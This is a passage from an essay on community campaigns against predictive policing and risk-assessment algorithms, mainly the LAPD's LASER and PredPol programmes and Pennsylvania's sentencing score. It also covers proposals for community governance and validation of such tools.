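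In practice, some areas ignored the points and took names from officers. Among the people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime. The active list was 53% Latino and 31% Black, but the coalition says that nearly half of those targeted were Black, in a city where less than a tenth of the population is Black. The inspector general noted that the list's racial make-up was close to that of people arrested for violent crime. That comparison can't show that the list was fair, because arrest records are skewed too.

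The coalition published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for an inspector general's review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The coalition spoke at a special Police Commission meeting that July. In August the commissioners ordered the review, and the LAPD suspended the offender lists without waiting for the results. The LAPD ended the rest of LASER in April 2019 and PredPol a year later.

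| | Offender lists, suspended August 2018 | LASER zones, ended April 2019 | PredPol, ended April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | The coalition's report and testimony came first | Critics and commissioners challenged the programme the day before | Opposition continued, including a letter from 450 academics |
| Inspector general | Had not yet reported | Found unreliable data and no clear effect on crime | Could not establish whether it reduced crime |
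| Cost | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason | The department's stated reason |

Campaigning probably mattered most for the offender lists. ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* reports that Police Chief Michel Moore cited "its criticism" and concerns about the programme's fairness.

The review's findings on the LASER zones gave critics evidence that was hard for the department to dismiss. Violent crime had fallen by 5% in the zones and by 4% elsewhere in the same police areas. Cars parked at three police buildings inside the zones accounted for up to about a third of the patrol time recorded there, which inflated the total. A police spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the data was "inconsistent" (*LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019), and one commissioner thanked community members for raising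 concerns for so long.

But the inspector general had recommended tighter rules and better data, not abolition, and the LAPD had been preparing a revised offender programme. Ending LASER went further than the review required, which suggests pressure from the public and the commissioners influenced the decision. The review might not have happened without the campaign.

The end of PredPol is harder to explain. The inspector general found that the LAPD was getting the software free in early 2019, and that in one month more than half of officers' visits to its hotspots lasted 30 seconds or less. That October, the department changed the programme but kept it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019). In an April 2020 memo, the police attributed the programme's end to the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches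 predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the department apparently expected to start paying. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "clearly the community rising up".

Both explanations could be partly right. A budget crisis forces a department to cut something, and a tool with no proven benefit and many critics is an easy choice. Without the pandemic, PredPol might have lasted longer.

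The coalition had no say over what followed. The LAPD announced a new framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the same month that its use of PredPol ended. The company PredPol later changed its name to Geolitica and presented itself as a tool for police accountability.

Something similar happened with licence-plate readers in 2026. The LAPD suspended its contract with Flock Safety in July after a long campaign and a lawsuit over public records, according to *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*, a Knock LA article by a community organiser. The department cited concerns about who owned the data. Two months later, the Police Commission approved the trial of Axon's plate readers. Campaigners can make a product too costly or embarrassing to keep, but a body with binding power over all plate readers could also have refused the replacement.

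### Pennsylvania's sentencing score

The campaign against Pennsylvania's sentencing score grew quickly. At a 2017 hearing, three people testified to a nearly empty room, according to The Appeal. New America's *Just How Transparent Can a Criminal Justice Algorithm Be?* (2018) reports that dozens of people filled a Philadelphia courtroom in June 2018 to object, and that nearly 2,000 others also raised concerns. Stein and Domingos, of the ACLU of Pennsylvania, report that in a few weeks the organisation and its allies got more than 1,000 people to contact members of the state's Commission on Sentencing.

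The Commission delayed the vote. One of its members, State Senator Sharif Street, told PublicSource that the tool was "on life support, at best". The Commission's staff revised the tool, but speakers at a hearing that December still opposed it, and several asked legislators to repeal the law behind it, according to WITF (2018). In August 2019 Philadelphia's mayor warned that the tool could lead to excessive incarceration and supervision, especially of men and boys of colour. He wanted the Commission to set up oversight and evaluate the results if it went ahead, according to the City of Philadelphia (2019).

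The Commission adopted the tool that September. The campaign had delayed its adoption and helped to weaken it, but one of the compromises could give some people a second risk score that was harder to examine than the first. Under the plan that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described shortly before the vote, people with high or low scores would be assessed again with whatever tool their county's probation department had. In Philadelphia, that was a complex algorithm whose workings were secret.

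The 11-member Commission had binding power over a criminal justice algorithm, since it designed the score and voted on it. People who had been in prison could speak at its hearings, but they had to persuade the officials who held the votes. The 2010 law also limited the Commission's power by requiring it to produce some kind of risk tool. In Rahman and Simonson's terms, the public hearings came too late, because legislators had made the most important decision eight years before the courtroom filled up. A commission like Okidegbe's would have the same weakness if the law that created it also required it to approve an algorithm.

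Two of the Philadelphia organisers, Hannah Sassaman and Reuben Jones, also wrote a paper with Robinson on how communities could govern pretrial scores. *Building Community Governance Over Risk Assessment* proposes "community validation". Statistical validation checks whether a tool's forecasts come true. Community validation would also check whether courts use the tool in ways that reduce the harms of mass incarceration, as the community defines them. A tool that predicts missed court dates well would still fail community validation if the jail population rose after judges started using it.

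They would also let courts use scores only to release people. A high score could trigger a hearing but could not justify detention by itself. This rule would limit the damage from a bad forecast. It would also bind the commission as well as the judge, which partly addresses the concern that laypeople would be harsh. The presentation describes the governance structures as "hard to build and hard to explain" and leaves open how community validation would work in practice.

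It also suggests applying algorithms to police and judges. *Aggregation at the Bottom* makes a related proposal. It argues that legal scholars have favoured pooling information to reform criminal justice only when people in power do it, and that pooling by people without power could reveal other ways to reduce incarceration. For example, families and defence lawyers could record what judges say when they detain someone with a high score. If the records showed that many judges treated the score as a reason for detention, a community commission could argue for changing the rules using evidence which the court's own statistics might never provide.
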